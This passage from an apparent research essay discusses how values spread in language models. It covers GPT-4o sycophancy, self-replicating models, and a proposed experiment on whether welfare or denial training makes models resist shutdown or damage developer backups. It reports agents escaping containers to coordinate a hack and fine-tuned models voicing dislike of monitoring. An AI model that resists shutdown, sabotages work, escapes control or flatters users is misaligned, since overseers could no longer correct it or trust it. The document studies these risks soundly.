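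Flattery probably explains why people stayed, but flattery alone would have produced more varied themes. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-4o "too sycophantic and annoying" after an update in late April. Lopez also came across a few personas that opposed the spiral ideas and seemed to be echoing their users. Yet people with very different interests ended up with the same themes, and some were upset to find other users posting what they took to be their own discoveries.

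Some users were plainly just imitating others. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes a Rolling Stone report that many users were working together to spread the ideas on Reddit and Discord. In the few transcripts Lopez found, users had often started from somebody else's seed, though she later wrote that the behaviour usually seemed to arise spontaneously. The audience may also have been small. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary that draws on reporting by The Verge, notes that many spiral accounts got little or no engagement.

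One reader objected that Lopez's account leaves out what the users believed. If they thought they were helping a trapped, conscious being, that would explain why they posted on its behalf, just as Christians distribute Bibles because they believe what is in them. Another reader answered that a pattern can spread in the same way whether or not its claims are true. That's right, but we still need psychology to explain which claims make people want to post. Once we have that explanation, it is unclear what calling the pattern a parasite adds, which is the same dilemma Kronfeldner raised for memetics.

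Even if seeds improved over time, that wouldn't show that selection was at work because, according to Lopez, people and chatbots designed and tested seeds on purpose. The testing could have improved them without any competition between seeds online. For now, GPT-4o's training seems the best explanation of how the wave started, and flattery and imitation seem to have helped sustain it. Of these explanations, selection has the least evidence.

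### Language models that do evolve

Language models can evolve if somebody builds them to. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) made tiny models whose one job is to write out a computer program when given the prompt "Let there be life!" This program serves as the model's genome. It runs in a sealed-off environment, where it builds a new model and trains it on the program's own text. The new model then gets the same prompt. Because a language model picks each character partly at random, it sometimes makes errors, which are the mutations.

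Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations, in which 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest were broken, since almost any change stops a program from working. So Hintze added comments, which are lines that the computer ignores. One model wrote "evs." for "ever" in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring had the same mistake. Nobody has this kind of evidence of descent for the spiral personas.

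To test selection, Hintze started again with a deliberately poor copier, which made exact copies only about 5.5% of the time. Each of the 100 models in a population got the same amount of computation, so models that copied themselves accurately and with less computation left more working offspring. After 16 generations, the average model copied itself exactly 92% of the time. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited the same two mutations. One widened the network and the other made it learn faster, and both greatly increased the number of exact copies. Hintze could name the copied features and show why they helped, as Edmonds had asked memeticists to do.

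Text that didn't help with copying decayed. In another line of descent, the program also contained 100 facts, such as the capital of France. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines had changed and the model answered only 84 of the questions correctly. A value in such a program would presumably decay the same way unless it helped the program get copied.

Selection also went wrong in ways Hintze didn't expect. When it favoured models that took few resources to copy, regardless of whether their offspring worked, a mutant that barely trained its offspring took over, and the population died out one generation later. In a different design, models passed on their weights directly, with random changes. These populations broke down or improved only a little, and twelve of them developed a mutation that switched off further mutation.

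Hintze acknowledges limits to the results. The evolving models had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, an AI coding agent wrote the first genome, and the models relied on the environment to run and train them, much as a virus relies on a cell. Hintze also tried one real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which taught a new model from its own text. After 2 billion tokens, the new model copied the genome almost perfectly but recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Hintze estimates that a population of 100 better copies would take one consumer graphics card about four and a half years.

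Large models are therefore unlikely to evolve in this way soon. Hintze is more worried about tiny models, which people could already select for a narrow task such as exploiting a security weakness. A large model that escaped could reproduce with far fewer resources by copying its weights file, but the copies would be identical, so natural selection could not act on them.

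## What would make a claim about value transmission testable?

The experiment recorded every parent and its offspring, so Hintze could name the mutations that spread. Most claims about values in chatbots have no such record, such as the claim that a new chatbot flatters its users because it learned from an older chatbot's text. Anyone making such a claim needs to say in advance what evidence would count against it.

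### Six requirements

Researchers have to define flattery, for example as agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a factual question, before they look at the new chatbot. Otherwise they can compare the two chatbots on many habits and report whichever one the chatbots share. If they test 20 unrelated habits with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to have spread, even if none did.

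The claim also has to name a channel, such as 10,000 of the older chatbot's replies in the new one's fine-tuning data. "Training data" is too vague, because a defender can always suggest another route if one turns out not to matter. Naming the channel also makes it harder to mistake the effects of something else, such as the faulty reward behind OpenAI's goblins, for effects of the text.

Some people make the stronger claim that flattering replies get into more training sets because they flatter. To test that, researchers need to measure how much each reply flatters, and how much users like it, before they count copies. Otherwise they repeat the circular reasoning about fitness that weakened memetics.

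They also need a comparison chatbot trained the same way, except that a blunt chatbot wrote the 10,000 replies. Without one, they may mistake similarity for transmission, as with the two children who both say "goed".

A rival explanation should predict something different. If the developers rewarded both chatbots for pleasing users, replacing the replies will make little difference and removing the reward will make a large one. If the researchers find only that both chatbots flatter equally often, they can't tell which explanation is right.

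Finally, they should write down a result that would refute the claim, for example that replacing the replies lowers the rate of flattery by less than five percentage points. This stops them from revising the claim to fit whatever happens, as a defender of the evil persona could.

The owl experiments meet nearly all of these requirements. The claim that later models learned Sydney's hostility from its transcripts specifies a trait and a channel but lacks a comparison.

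### What researchers can do to a model but not to a culture

The most direct way to test whether a set of documents affected a model is to retrain the model without them, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI. Historians can't run a similar test of how the Gospels affected the late Roman Empire. But retraining is expensive, and researchers have to decide which documents to remove.

Researchers can also repeat a training run to see how much of a result is due to chance, but the repeats have to be independent. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate a teacher's number lists affected subliminal learning much more than the seed used to train the student. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained five students for each trait, but all five learned from the same 10,000 examples. Their surprising finding that some students came to like elephants less may therefore be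 partly due to that particular batch of lists.

Data attribution tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples by estimating how an answer would change if an example were left out of training. Only retraining gives the exact figure, so most methods approximate it. One common method calculates how a small training step on a document would change each weight, does the same for the answer, multiplies the two changes for each weight, and adds up the results. A positive total suggests that training on the document made the answer more likely.

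Such estimates need checking. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes one good check, which is to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain from scratch with the same settings and see whether the original answer becomes less likely. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests attribution on invented facts, so the researchers know exactly which documents the model could have learned each fact from. Attribution worked less well when the data contained redundant or distracting documents.

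A value is hard to trace to particular training documents when many of them encourage it. If 1,000 stories each encourage honesty, removing any one of them will change almost nothing, even if removing all of them would change a lot. A method that scores documents one at a time can easily miss their combined effect.

Vetter and colleagues showed why attribution alone isn't enough. After linking misalignment in four open models to web stories about villains and domination, they fine-tuned models on those stories. This did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did, so the format or the machine-written phrasing must matter as well as the subject. The study is limited because the pre-training data are secret and the researchers had to search a substitute collection of a million documents. They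 also used only one random seed and an AI judge. Fine-tuning on a story is also different from pre-training on it, so the stories may still have helped to create the villainous features.

Researchers can also alter such features directly, as Wang and colleagues did with the "toxic persona". This needs a control too, because strongly altering almost anything inside a model may make it behave oddly. Vetter and colleagues listed the features that fine-tuning had changed most, then compared some they chose for their meaning with others picked at random. In three models, the features chosen for their meaning produced misaligned answers 2% to 5% of the time on average, at their most effective settings, and the random ones did so 0.2% of the time or less.

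### Should a model learn that its welfare matters?

A current dispute would make a good test. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model that its moral status is deeply uncertain and that the company is working on its welfare. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, thinks this is dangerous. He argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that a model that has learned it may be conscious will act as if it is entitled to freedoms and protections, and that people may be unable to control it. In podcast remarks reported in December by TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he said that telling models in training about plans to protect their welfare makes them "extremely difficult to control".

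His essay describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told to get the best score on a benchmark, broke out of their containers and coordinated a hacking attack. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that people were violating their rights, but he doesn't suggest that they actually believed this. The incident is good evidence that agents can escape control without welfare training, but it can't show whether such training would make things worse.

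Marks and colleagues worry about the opposite policy, training the Assistant to deny that it deserves moral consideration. They think the Assistant, like most human characters, may believe that it does. The model may then infer that the Assistant is lying, perhaps because somebody forced it to, and that it resents its developer. A resentful Assistant might sabotage the developer's work. Marks and colleagues would prefer training data in which the Assistant is genuinely comfortable with how people use it.

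Both claims could be true, since both policies could backfire. An experiment that compared only welfare training with denial training could miss this. If each raised resistance to control from 10% to 15%, the two models would look the same, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither policy has an effect.

*When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) describes work in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to claim to be conscious. The models also began to express sadness about shutdown, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored and a desire for autonomy, though none of these were in the training text. This is probably the best evidence for Suleyman's view. But the models stayed cooperative on practical tasks, so it is unclear whether they would be any harder to control.

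Evidence on denial is less direct. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) removed the internal direction that three open models use to refuse harmful requests. The models' average rating of their own mind rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 10, and their rating of animals' minds rose from 4.0 to 5.6, closer to the human average of about 6.3. They conclude that safety training had lowered both ratings, and that training a model not to claim a mind can change its answers about animals and God. But removing the direction also made the models comply with harmful requests, so it did much more than undo a denial of consciousness. They didn't test whether the models resisted control.

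Researchers also disagree about whether models treat such denials as lies. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) applied several classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether it takes a statement to be true, and found no sign that open models were lying when they denied being sentient. But *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that suppressing features related to deception and role-play made a Llama model report experiences more often. Both papers studied models whose training was already complete, so neither shows how denial training would change a model that hasn't had it.

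### The training arms

Ishikawa and colleagues found that almost any extra training made their models somewhat worse, so the comparison shouldn't be with a model that got none. Instead, they trained one set of models to express feelings and a matching set, with the reward reversed, to express none. This design is good at separating the effect of the training's content from the damage that extra training does anyway. Here, though, the reversed training is one of the policies in dispute, so the experiment also needs a set of models given neutral training.

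| Arm | What the documents say | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | This assistant may have interests, and its developer tries to protect them | Suleyman's warning |
| Bare denial | This assistant says it has no feelings or moral status, and gives no reason | Marks and colleagues' warning |
| Explained denial | The same, with the developer's honest reasons for thinking it true | Whether the apparent lie causes the trouble |
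| Another AI's welfare | The welfare documents, but about a different company's assistant | Whether any text about AI welfare has the same effect |
| Neutral | This assistant's languages and file formats | The effect of extra training |

The welfare documents should resemble what Anthropic tells Claude. If they described an enslaved assistant that longs for freedom, we would learn little about the constitution from a bad result. All five sets should also contain the same number of documents, matched in length and style.

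Documents of this kind can change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although the training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Most finished chatbots have already learned to deny having feelings, so a neutral arm built on one of them would be a second denial arm. It would be better to start each arm from a base model, train it on one set of documents, and then give every arm the same training in being helpful, with all discussion of AI minds removed.

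### What to measure

Both sides should agree on which outcome to measure before anyone trains a model, especially since Microsoft and Anthropic sell competing products. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026), Microsoft is drafting a code that would forbid AI systems to resist shutdown, pursue unauthorized objectives, avoid oversight or behave differently when they detect a test. Suleyman would have little reason to object to a measure taken from that list. The measure should also include sabotage, which Marks and colleagues predict.

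For example, each model could work as a coding agent on 100 tasks in a sealed environment. In half, it is shown that an operator is about to shut it down, and it has access to the file that carries out the shutdown. In the other half, it has access to its developer's backups, which it has no reason to touch. The main outcome is the share of tasks in which it blocks the shutdown or damages the backups.

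A model may also block a shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off, which has nothing to do with welfare. To test this explanation, the researchers could change half of the shutdown tasks so that the shutdown comes after the work is complete. A model that resists only because its task is unfinished should then allow the shutdown, while one that has learned to protect itself should still resist.

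The models' statements about their own welfare shouldn't count towards the main outcome. Suleyman himself accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning, arguing that if developers train Claude on a document that calls its moral status uncertain, Claude's expressions of uncertainty are no evidence about that status. Likewise, if a model trained on welfare documents says it deserves protection, we learn only that it absorbed the documents. The researchers should still ask the models about their welfare, because if the answers are the same in every arm of the experiment, the training probably didn't work.

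What a model says can also differ from what it does, as it did for Chua and colleagues' cooperative models. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) therefore combines verbal reports with behavioural tests. If a model says it dreads shutdown but never touches the file, it has learned a way of talking but may not have acquired a value.

Many experiments use an AI judge to score answers, and a judge can make different mistakes in different arms. Suppose that 10% of answers in both the welfare and neutral arms are really hostile to oversight. The judge flags all of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers in the neutral arm and 10% in the welfare arm, where the language is more emotional. The measured rates will be 14.5% and 19%, a gap of 4.5 points, even though the true rates are equal. Checking the log for changes to a file avoids this problem. Where researchers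 need a judge, they should hide from it which arm each answer came from and compare a sample of its scores with people's. Van der Weijden and colleagues also chose a judge from a different model family, in case models score answers from their own family too highly.

The prompt can matter as much as the training. One student model's preference for wolves mostly disappeared when the prompt lacked the line calling it "Qwen". Researchers should therefore test each model under several system prompts, including ones it never saw in training. They should decide beforehand how to combine the results and how to count garbled or missing answers, which may be more common in some arms of the experiment than in others.

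### How many training runs?

Suppose the neutral models interfere in 10% of tasks, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 15%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of independent answers needed in each arm is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

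Training one model per arm isn't enough, even if each is given 680 tasks, because answers from one model share whatever was peculiar about its training run and so aren't independent. The within-run correlation measures this dependence, and is 0 if runs in the same arm differ only by chance in their answers. If the average rate is 10%, a correlation of just 0.05 means that the underlying rates of individual runs typically differ from the average by about 7 points, which is more than the effect the researchers are looking for.

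With *m* answers per run and a correlation of *ρ* between answers from the same run, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For 100 answers per run and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so each arm needs about 4,050 answers, or 41 training runs. Collecting 1,000 answers per run would only reduce this to 35 runs.

Researchers often train only about five models per condition. That is enough to detect a very large effect, such as the one on the GPT-4.1 students' favourite animals and trees. With five runs per arm, this design could reliably detect only a rise from 10% to about 26% or more. The correlation of 0.05 is also a guess, and a small pilot study should estimate it first. The experiment would need only 14 runs per arm if the correlation were 0.01, but 142 if it were 0.2.

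The two main comparisons are between the welfare arm and the neutral arm, and between the bare-denial arm and the neutral arm. Researchers could keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% by allowing 2.5% for each comparison, which raises the requirement to 50 runs per arm and 250 in total. Each run should use newly generated documents, for the reason Nief and colleagues found. This is feasible for a small open model but far too expensive for the largest ones.

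### Which result would favour whom?

| Interference compared with the neutral arm | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Higher with welfare documents only | Suleyman is right about welfare training, and denial looks safe |
| Higher with bare denial only | Marks and colleagues are right about denial, and Suleyman's warning fails |
| Higher with both | Both warnings are right |
| Higher with neither | Both warnings fail for this model, if the estimates are precise enough |

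To conclude "higher with neither", the researchers have to do more than fail to find a difference. With 50 runs per arm, and about 10% interference in each, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 3 points. A measured difference close to zero would therefore rule out a rise of 5 points, and the researchers should agree beforehand that this would count as a refutation.

The remaining arms test the reasons behind the warnings. If documents about another company's assistant raised interference as much as the welfare documents did, the cause would be text about AI welfare in general. Anthropic could not fix that just by rewriting its constitution, because the web is full of such text, including Suleyman's essay. If bare denial raised interference but explained denial didn't, that would support Marks and colleagues' idea that the interference comes from an apparent lie. The lie-detection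 classifiers should then also respond more strongly to the bare denials. If both kinds of denial raised interference equally and the classifiers found no difference, denial might still be a bad policy, but Marks and colleagues' explanation of why would be in doubt.

A null result in a small model would be only mildly reassuring. Chua and colleagues found the largest changes in GPT-4.1 and smaller ones in two open models, so training a small model on text about its welfare may not affect how it responds to a shutdown. A clear rise would give Microsoft or Anthropic good reason to pay for the same experiment on a larger model.
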